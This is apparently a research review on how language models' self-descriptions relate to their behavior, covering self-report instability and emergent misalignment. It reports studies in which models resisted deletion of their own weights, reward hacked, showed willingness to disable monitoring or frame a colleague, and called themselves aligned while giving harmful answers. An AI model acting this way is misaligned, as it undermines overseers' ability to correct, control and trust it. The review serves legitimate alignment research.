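To test whether a model's self-description affects its behavior, researchers would need training that changes only the self-description, which is hard to achieve. When Blandfort fine-tuned models to predict how they would behave, the training also changed the behavior they were predicting. Gemma's behavior barely changed, but Llama's changed so much that its new self-description partly matched the model as it was before fine-tuning.

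Hao and Ho's training could have influenced choices in at least three ways. The models reasoned in writing before answering, so they might have written down the learned definition and drawn a conclusion from it, in which case the self-description itself helped cause the choice. Training might instead have changed a self-representation that affects both the answer to "what are you?" and the decision about deletion. Or it might have taught the models that parameters, or goals, are what matters about any AI system, not just themselves. The models made similar choices about an unrelated deployment's successor, which fits the third possibility.

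Hao and Ho did not examine the models' activations, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Removing the written reasoning would test the first. To test the third, researchers could write two prompts describing the same deletion, one in which the model would be deleted and one in which an unrelated system would be. If training raised resistance equally in both, the effect would not depend on the model itself being threatened.

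Other experiments changed behavior by describing what AI systems do instead of what they are. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers even on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, from 40 to 6 percent. A difference remained after later training. On questions that did have matching documents, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, models gave misaligned answers 34 percent of the time without the added documents and 9 percent with them. The models were again choosing between two options, but their training included examples of conduct, so they had less to infer than Hao and Ho's models did.

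Training can also change a model's statements without changing the behavior one might expect to follow from them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favorably, but still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to do it. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that learned self-descriptions can depend heavily on framing. When the prompt told a model to set aside its guidelines, it made one particular assertion 12 percent of the time after an early stage of later training and 76 percent of the time in the released version.

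### Why persona prompts did less

Han and colleagues' persona prompts hardly changed behavior, which seems to conflict with results where one line about identity reversed a preference. Lehr and colleagues also used prompts, so the difference can't simply be that fine-tuning is stronger than prompting.

A better explanation is how directly the description bears on the task. "You are this set of weights" bears fairly directly on a proposal to delete those weights, and telling GPT-4o that it is Gemini gives it an obvious side in a comparison between Gemini and GPT. But "You are self-controlled" doesn't imply how many cards to turn over in a game that never mentions self-control. An identity should affect choices most when the question mentions what the model has learned to identify with, and least when the model has to notice the connection itself.

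The two groups of studies also measured different kinds of outcome. Hao and Ho asked the models to decide what should happen to themselves, which is much closer to self-report than a card game is. On that reading, their results agree rather well with the persona results, because changing a model's self-description reliably changes its answers about itself but has less effect, or none, on its other behavior. The practical tasks on which Chua and colleagues' models stayed cooperative fit the same pattern.

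Researchers could test a prediction of this account with the models Hao and Ho already have. They could give the version trained to identify with its weights an ordinary maintenance job in which one routine step deletes the last copy of those weights, without asking for its approval. If it skips that step more often than the version trained to identify with its goal, the identity has changed how the model acts as well as how it answers.

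## What unstable answers do and do not show about the self

A common argument that language models have no stable self starts from what they say when someone asks them about themselves:

1. A model's answers about itself change when someone rewords or repeats the question.
2. Therefore the model has no stable representation of itself.
3. Therefore no trait can persist in it.

The step from 1 to 2 assumes that the answers come from a self-representation and would be stable if it were stable. But the same internal state can lead to different answers if the wording, the rating scale or the random choice of tokens changes. The step from 2 to 3 assumes that a trait needs a self-representation to keep it in place, but a habit can persist without one.

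### The same question ten times

Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, takes the step from 1 to 2. Five small open models answered 21 questions about their identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. Each model answered each question ten times at each of three temperatures, in new sessions, for a total of 3,150 answers.

Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs. A classifier, trained to recognise logical relations between sentences, labelled each pair as agreeing, neutral or contradictory. The table shows the percentage of contradictory pairs.

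| Model | Parameters (billions) | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 19 | 32 | 34 |
| Hermes 3 | 3 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| StableLM Zephyr | 3 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral Instruct | 7 | 13 | 21 | 23 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7 | 29 | 31 | 29 |

A model might call itself just a program in one answer and self-aware in the next. The classifier seems to have caught such cases reasonably well. When ten people rated the consistency of 80 pairs, its contradiction scores had a rank correlation of −0.71 with their ratings, while a standard measure of semantic similarity had almost none (0.08). But it missed some instability in StableLM, which contradicted itself less at higher temperatures but kept adopting different personas.

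Prestes concludes that such answers "do not amount to robust narrative stability or durable self-representation". This is fair if it means only that the answers are poor evidence of a self-representation. But the answers don't show that the models lack one, because the study measured self-descriptions, not activations. Prestes also says that the measures don't directly reveal a model's internals.

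The repetitions are especially weak evidence of a changing self-representation. All ten runs start from the same weights and the same prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The answers diverge because the software picks tokens at random. Suppose a model always has an 80 percent chance of calling itself a program and a 20 percent chance of claiming to be a person. The share of contradictory pairs will then be

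2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

which is about TinyLlama's rate at the middle temperature, although nothing in this imaginary model has changed between runs. A fixed 80–20 split might still mean that the model has no settled view of what it is. But that would be a lack of commitment, which is different from a self-representation that keeps changing.

### The same questionnaire in 250 orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to 0 in all but their reasoning experiments, so random sampling can't explain most of their results.

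Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. For a single question, a model would reach 0.3 by answering 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time. Replacing human-centered statements, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the ratings about as variable as before.

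The models received the questions one at a time, with their earlier answers kept in context. Without that history, the order of the questions could not affect the answers. The effect of shuffling is therefore a form of priming, like the effect of a questionnaire on later sycophancy. Keeping the history made answers to paraphrased questions more variable in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones.

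Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior, and they warn of sudden shifts in medical or legal advice. But they measured only self-reports, which they acknowledge as a limitation. To link self-reports to behavior, they cite experiments in which models predicted their own short answers or described behavior they had learned in fine-tuning. Those experiments don't show that a personality score predicts the advice a model gives, and Han and colleagues found little sign that such scores predict behavior.

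Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar data. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in 2,500 settings and found that its Big Five scores varied less than human scores do. This is a lenient standard if the human scores come from many people, since people differ from one another. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found volatile scores, but it treats a model's trait as a distribution of scores instead of concluding that the model has no trait.

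### Splitting up the variation

A score can vary because the models differ, because the wording differs, or because of random sampling. If these effects simply add up, so do their variances:

total variance = variance between models + variance from wording + variance from sampling

In this invented example, two models rate their own caution from 0 to 100 under three wordings that mean the same thing. The table gives each model's average rating. Half of the individual answers are 5 points above that average, and half are 5 points below.

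| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am careful" | 80 | 70 |
| "I avoid needless risks" | 65 | 55 |
| "I never act rashly" | 50 | 40 |

The overall average is 60, and each model's average is 5 points from it, so the variance between models is 25. The wordings shift the ratings by +15, 0 and −15 points, which gives a variance of (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. Sampling adds another 25, for a total of 200. Wording therefore accounts for 75 percent of the total variance. Model A's rating of its own caution ranges from 45 to 85.

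Now suppose that both models play the card game in new sessions without the questionnaire in the context, so its wording can't affect how they play. Model A always turns over 8 cards and Model B always turns over 20. Their dispositions are stable, and the self-reports rank the two models correctly under every wording. If Model A turned over 20 cards and Model B 8, the ratings would be just as unstable, but the ranking would be wrong. We therefore can't tell from the spread of the ratings whether the ranking is correct.

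Wording distorts a comparison between models more when it affects them differently. If "I never act rashly" lowered only Model A's average by another 20 points, to 30, Model B would look more careful on that question. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it adds a fourth term to the sum.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured all four terms in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4 percent in how many ideas the models gave. The first figure isn't surprising, since some of the prompts encouraged creativity. But both figures come from the same responses, so even within one experiment, how much a model depends on its prompt varies with what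 is measured.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between 244 models made up only 3 percent of the total variance in personality scores. This shows that the questionnaire is poor at telling models apart. The models could still have stable traits, because the share would also be small if every model had the same steady trait, just as readings from a hundred accurate thermometers in one room would hardly differ.

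### Steady answers can be empty too

If unstable answers don't show that a trait is missing, stable ones don't show that it is present. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer to a questionnaire item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and ε is noise. The number k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". The bias b is a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content.

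On a five-point scale with m = 3, a model with no leaning either way on anxiety (θ = 3) but a bias of +1 will answer 4 to both items, agreeing that it worries and that it stays calm. If it does so every time, a questionnaire without reversed items would record it as reliably anxious.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire, with each item in a new session. The bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models were generally less biased than the others, but still more biased than people on most traits.

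Models may also recognise a questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) suggests this is one reason they give similar ratings to items on the same trait. The similarity did not appear when the researchers used the probabilities of generated text instead of ratings.

### When answers and behavior differ in stability

Kocielnik and colleagues compared sessions with and without a questionnaire in view. The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent, but their sycophantic behavior was not. Anyone who judged the models by their answers would have thought their sycophancy was stable, though it was the behavior that changed most. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people's self-reports are also steadier over time than their specific acts.

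For implicit bias, by contrast, the models' biased associations were almost identical in the two kinds of session, with a correlation of at least +0.90 for every model, while their reports about bias were less consistent and in the wrong direction. The scoring may explain the wrong direction, but it doesn't explain why the behavior was so stable. This is the clearest measured case of a fixed disposition alongside a less stable and misleading self-report.

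### Letting a model say "it depends"

Some instability comes from the answer options a model is given. A model that is indifferent between privacy and creativity but has to choose one may choose differently when the wording changes, even if its indifference is stable.

Averaging over many wordings doesn't solve this problem if every wording forces a choice. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces the variation from items, wordings and repeated runs. The effect of a fixed setting, such as the temperature or scoring method, shrinks only if researchers repeat the test with different settings.

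*Mind the Gap*, published in January 2026, varied the answer options for 24 models. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which value should take priority in every pair drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas and credited each choice to the values behind it. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings of the 16 values.

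| Options for stated preferences | Options for choices in dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two values only | Two actions only | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" and "depends" | Two actions only | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" and "depends" | Also "equal" and "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

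Llama's weights were the same in each test, so its apparent inconsistency depended heavily on the answer options. The researchers left "equal" and "depends" answers out of the rankings. In the second arrangement, this removed weak preferences that a forced choice would have turned into noise. In the third, many models avoided choosing in most dilemmas, so the rankings were based on the few decisions that remained. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean these models acted against their stated values.

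The second arrangement doesn't prove that models have firm values either. Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of the questions about stated preferences, so the better match covers only the comparisons where they stated a preference. Putting a model's own ranking in its system prompt did not reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking, and it made the match worse for Claude models.

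### In defense of the instability argument

A defender could object that having a fixed disposition is too weak a test of stability. A model's weights don't change between sessions, so even the most erratic model has a fixed probability of each action in each exact situation. If that were enough for stability, every model would be stable, and calling a model stable would not distinguish it from any other.

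This is a good objection, and it means that stability requires more than a fixed list of probabilities, which should also stay similar when a situation changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Models sometimes fail this test in their behavior as well as their answers. For instance, filling in a personality questionnaire made models much less likely to give in to a user's opinion afterwards. Tosato and colleagues could reasonably argue that a model so sensitive to question order will probably be sensitive to irrelevant details elsewhere, but the steady bias results show that this isn't always so.

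But dependence on context isn't always a fault. A model that gambles with points but not with a user's files has a stable profile. The defender needs cases where the behavior changes although nothing relevant to the decision has.

The defender can also point to drift within a conversation, which Lu and colleagues observed inside models as well as in their replies. Self-reports can stay misleadingly steady during such drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters through long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reported scores of the most intense characters rose by only 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those characters fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt.

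*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found a different pattern. Across 50 separate conversations, the simulated patients' questionnaire scores were nearly identical, and 30 percent of item-condition combinations had exactly the same score every time. But over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation, the scores rose in four of five models. Repeating the questionnaire only in new conversations would not have revealed this rise. Both studies used prompted characters, so the Assistant persona might drift less or differently.

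### Evidence that would show instability

To test whether a model's self-description is stable, researchers should vary the wording without changing the meaning, include reversed items, allow "it depends" as an answer, and sample each version many times. If the model still calls itself careful under one wording and reckless under another, its self-description is unstable. Studies by Prestes and by Tosato and colleagues provide good evidence of unstable self-description in the models they tested, although neither study controlled for all of these factors.

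Studying self-representation requires measurements inside the model. Researchers would record a signal just before the model answers each wording of a question, and check that changing the signal changes the answer. If the signal stayed the same while the answers varied, the reporting would be unstable. If irrelevant changes of wording changed the signal, and the answers changed with it, the self-representation itself would be unstable. Finding a suitable signal is the hard part for a trait such as caution.

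To test whether a disposition is stable, researchers should reword the situation instead of the questionnaire. They could have the card player play the same hands in new sessions, with the rules reordered or the cards renamed. A difference of a few percentage points would be weak evidence of instability, since a rate near 50 percent measured over 100 independent hands has a standard error of 5 points. If the model usually stopped after 8 cards under one version of the rules and after 25 under another with the same odds, its card play would be unstable. Liu and colleagues' profiles were highly reproducible within each role, which suggests that models' choices in short scenarios are not always unstable.

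Even if a model failed all three tests, that wouldn't show that its unstable self-representation caused its unstable behavior. To test this, researchers would need to stabilise the self-representation, for example by holding the relevant activations at a fixed value, and see whether the card play became steadier too.

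## How a trait spreads from one context to another

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to keep its system prompt private, and trains it to tell users that it doesn't have one. The purpose is defensible, but Marks and colleagues advise against training untruthful answers because they expect it to make the Assistant a character who is more willing to lie. They would rather teach the model to say, truthfully, that it can't share the prompt. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that developers train to deny having preferences. If the denials misrepresent the model, the dishonesty might spread to its other self-reports.

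A common version of this worry is that a model which deceives for a good cause will come to see itself as deceptive, and will then deceive elsewhere. But the lie could spread in at least three ways:

- Direct route: training strengthens weights or features that produce deceptive text, and other tasks use the same ones. The model's representation of itself doesn't have to change. Characters in the stories it writes should lie more too.
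- Character route: training makes the model represent the Assistant as deceptive, and the model then writes what such a character would write. A lie with a clearly good reason should spread less, because it implies less about the Assistant.
- Statement route: the model describes itself as willing to lie, in a reply or in its written reasoning, and then acts on the description. Removing or replacing the description should stop the spread.

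A trait that spreads through training should appear in new sessions, whereas one that spreads within a conversation should disappear once the earlier text is gone. Any of the three routes could also operate within a conversation. A lie in the transcript might make further deceptive text more likely, suggest a deceptive character, or lead the model to call itself a liar. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues note in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment without any training.

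### Learning about oneself from one's own acts

The idea that how people act changes how they see themselves comes from psychology. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often work out their attitudes by observing their own behavior, as an outsider would. Someone who notices that they always eat brown bread may conclude that they like it. Bem supported the theory by describing attitude experiments to outside observers, who could estimate the participants' attitudes without access to their feelings.

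In the rival theory, cognitive dissonance, people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept that self-perception better explains cases where attitudes are vague, while dissonance better explains cases where an act clearly contradicts a belief. Choice matters in both theories. For example, a lie your employer orders you to tell is weaker evidence about you than one you volunteer.

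In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in GPT-4o. The model wrote a favorable or unfavorable essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay, rely on its broad knowledge, and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the larger of two experiments, with 900 runs, they told the model which essay to write in half of the runs. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

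| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Unfavorable | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favorable and unfavorable conditions was 2.32 when the model had a choice and 1.76 when it did not, so about three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice. Harvard University's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports a difference of 1.5 points in ratings of Putin's overall leadership when the model had a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has an analog of human selfhood.

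In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment but sometimes put a finished essay in the user's message. The ratings still shifted in the essay's direction, although the model had not written it. This is good evidence that the basic shift needs no self-perception. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between orders and choices, which was the main evidence for selfhood. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and offer new data that they believe invalidate the critique.

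Even the effect of choice may have a simpler explanation. Offering a choice also changes the wording of the prompt, and small changes in wording often affect models' answers. Because the experiment measured the model's opinion of Putin, it also doesn't show that a model's acts change its view of itself or that a trait spreads. To test whether a trait spreads, researchers could have a model lie and later give it an unrelated opportunity to lie.

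### What bad training examples imply about the Assistant

Most of the evidence on how training spreads a trait comes from research on emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

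When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, which treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character, explains this well. In the language of probability,

odds of malice afterwards = odds before × P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful)

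Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. If a malicious programmer would insert an unrequested flaw half the time and a helpful one would do so 1 percent of the time, one example of such a flaw multiplies the odds by 50, to 1 to 20. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, both programmers would probably supply it, and the odds would hardly change. The numbers are invented, and training does not literally do this calculation, but the example shows why nearly identical code could have such different effects.

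Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting, where they rewrite the training prompts to request the bad behavior. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The direct route could also explain why inoculation prompting works. A request for insecure code might activate features for following instructions instead of those for causing harm, or the model might learn to misbehave only when a prompt asks for it.

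Marks and colleagues also point to evidence from inside GPT-4o. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly, and steering with it could increase or suppress the behavior. In pretraining text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing representation of a type of character, but it isn't evidence that the representation was specifically about the Assistant.

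*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in which models that learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in scoring, became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chat but not on agentic tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the spread. The character route predicts this, because reward hacking then no longer implies bad character. However, similar documents from Jose and Stastny did not prevent broad misalignment.

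#### A weak effect in a smaller model

Nadaf tested the effect of framing in Qwen2.5 14B by calculating how the first step of fine-tuning would change the model's answers to unrelated questions. In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, a step on insecure code pushed the model more towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code framed as educational, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the push the two steps had in common. A step on ordinary, harmless chat data pushed in the misaligned direction at least as strongly as insecure code did.

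After 375 steps, the expected difference did not appear. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The framing effect that best supports the character route may therefore depend heavily on the model.

### Misalignment without a self

Broad misalignment could also arise because it is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise medical questions. A general tendency to give bad advice would fit the same training examples more simply. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work suggesting that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a narrow failure. It also cites a finding that harmful answers after fine-tuning depend on how far a question is from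 the training data. This relationship was different when a model was prompted to play an evil persona, which counts against explaining the harmful answers as a general switch to an evil character.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) reproduced much of the effect in a model without fine-tuning it. They ran 6,000 coding requests through Qwen3.5 27B and through a version fine-tuned on insecure code, then averaged the differences between the two sets of activations. Adding the resulting vectors to the original model made it give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested. Overall, the steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one, and its answers contained less irrelevant code.

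The vectors were computed while the two models were reading requests, before either had written a reply. The change therefore doesn't require a written self-description, although the steered model could still write one later. The tests mostly measured whether the model would help with harmful requests, so the vectors may have weakened its tendency to refuse without giving it a malicious character.

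### Turning persona features up and down

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared each with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "uncensored" personas became more active in the harmful versions, while those for refusal, safety and the Assistant's identity became less active.

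Steering showed that some of these features can cause misalignment. Steering the unmodified Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made it give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent for fine-tuned versions. Only about a fifth of the selected features produced misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did. The features that produced misalignment described more than one kind of character. In Gemma 2, one led to declarations of world domination, while another led to rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

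The researchers could also reduce misalignment by strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about the Assistant's role reduced misaligned answers after medical training from 23 to 2 percent. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the rate from 27.5 to 1.3 percent. Because that feature has little to do with identity, the Llama result does not by itself show that restoring the model's identity restores its behavior.

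#### Villains on the web

To find out where the harmful features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' own pretraining data, which isn't public. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of coercion, but also sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects.

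Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment. Even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, and almost a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another model wrote, using the documents as inspiration, raised misalignment to about 10 percent with few incoherent answers. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on similar material based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of only 4 percent.

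Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the Assistant's role, instead of creating a new character. If so, the model learns little about the Assistant from a web page about a villain and much more from villainous answers to a user's questions. The experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that a chat model learns more coherently from machine-written text in a familiar format.

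#### Removing the character during training

Nadaf's directions come closer to isolating a speaker. The model processed the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response did not change, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In four unrelated fields, this procedure gave overlapping sets of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

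Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

The first result resembles the test proposed at the start of this report, which was to block the change in self-representation. But Nadaf's intervention also eliminated the narrow behavior that the model was supposed to learn. We wouldn't expect a model that hasn't learned to give bad advice about sports to give bad advice about anything else. The subspace might also represent reckless speakers in general rather than the Assistant in particular.

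Nadaf also found that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four fields produced more broad misalignment than concentrating it in one. On the character account, four kinds of bad advice are better evidence of a bad adviser than a larger amount of one kind. On the direct account, training strengthens general harmfulness most because it is all that the four fields share.

### What misaligned models say about themselves

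If fine-tuning gives a model a worse character, the model might also describe itself as worse. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, a study from February 2026, tested this in three sizes of GPT-4.1. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

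After each stage, the models rated themselves on qualities such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. They chose a word, gave a number, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the two qualities. The researchers separately rated the models' answers to provocative questions, keeping the most harmful of ten attempts. Both measures were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 before fine-tuning.

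| Training data | Harmful behavior after bad training | Self-rating after bad training | Harmful behavior after retraining | Self-rating after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmful behavior and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. The researchers take this as an example of behavioral self-awareness, since no prompt showed the models examples of their own behavior. They acknowledge that the models might simply have learned from the fine-tuning to call themselves misaligned.

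All three routes predict the correlation. In the direct route, whatever makes harmful text more likely also makes harmful self-descriptions more likely. In the character route, the model takes on a malicious character and describes itself as that character would. In the statement route, the model's view of itself as harmful makes it act harmfully. The trivia models have an even simpler explanation, which is that a model that has learned to answer questions incorrectly may call itself evil because that is also an incorrect answer.

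After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell most of the way back, but their behavior remained fairly harmful, mainly in the two smaller models. The harmful behavior evidently did not depend on the models still describing themselves as harmful.

#### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a clearer separation in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 32B on each of six kinds of bad data, then asked each version whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. They counted a question as answered harmfully if at least one of ten attempts was harmful.

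| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description (%) | Questions with a harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Legal advice | 0 | 92 |
| Security advice | 0 | 97 |

The last three versions also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model was asked to pick its own response from a pair, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time if its response was harmless and 14 percent if it was very harmful. The financial model correctly identified 99 percent of its very harmful responses.

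So a trait can spread widely while a model consistently describes itself as good, which makes it hard to argue that the statement route is necessary. But the models' self-descriptions did change on a self-rating test like the one in the February study, where the same three versions scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

The results are less of a problem for the character route. A malicious character might well claim to be harmless, and a deceptive one almost certainly would. Because the persona selection model is compatible with either answer, self-descriptions are a poor test of it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthens traits that affect behavior without strengthening those that affect self-report. They found nearly perpendicular directions for the two kinds of trait, but the steering experiments on risk showed that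 such directions can still share later processing.

Some models were trained to claim consciousness before being trained on harmful advice. The consciousness training made them rate themselves as more misaligned but hardly changed how often they gave harmful answers.

### A bad character or a broken one?

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning breaks up the Assistant's character instead of replacing it with a coherent malicious one. They studied GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B, using insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and unpopular artistic preferences, which also cause misalignment.

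Researchers asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, then grouped similar answers and checked whether the answers named the right model or developer. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most of the misaligned versions gave many more, in some cases dozens, and often got their identity wrong. One exception was the GPT-4.1 version that had learned to write insecure code, whose stated identity stayed largely intact until the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string.

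Self-recognition declined more consistently. In a test where the models had to pick their own news summary from a pair, every misaligned version fell to about chance except the Seed-OSS version trained on artistic preferences. The insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 also did worse, although it could still say what it was.

These results don't rule out a coherent bad character. The question "Who are you?" mainly tests whether a model knows its name and maker, and a character could be reliably malicious while confused about both. When Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same kinds of financial and medical advice, it identified with the misaligned description almost every time.

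#### Training models to recognise themselves

Tagade and colleagues next tested whether strengthening self-recognition would reduce misalignment. They trained models to identify their own summaries in 2,000 pairs, each containing one summary by the model and one by Claude. Control models received the same amount of training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge. The researchers averaged four measures of misalignment: false answers to factual questions, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague.

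Self-recognition training after the harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment, but so did the other three treatments. In GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on unpopular artistic preferences, all four lowered average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen, correct advice was the most effective treatment and self-recognition the least. Reversing misalignment therefore doesn't seem to require repairing the model's ability to recognize its own writing.

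When the extra training came before the harmful fine-tuning, self-recognition was the only treatment that never made the results substantially worse. In GPT-4.1, it was also the only one that improved all four measures. In Qwen, training on correct financial and medical advice worsened the later misalignment from risky financial advice. Correct medical advice did beat self-recognition in one Seed-OSS experiment.

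The opposite intervention used the same summaries with random answers, so that the model learned nothing reliable about which were its own. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed-OSS compared with harmful fine-tuning alone, whether it came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them. Random answers to any question might have had a similar effect, and a control with random answers about which summary was longer would have helped test this.

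#### Training on self-descriptions

In other experiments relevant to the statement route, Tagade and colleagues asked a misaligned GPT-4.1 about its nature and feelings, then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the answers. The fine-tuned model became at least as misaligned as the model that gave the answers, mainly on the two tests that involved taking action. Fine-tuning on the original GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no such effect.

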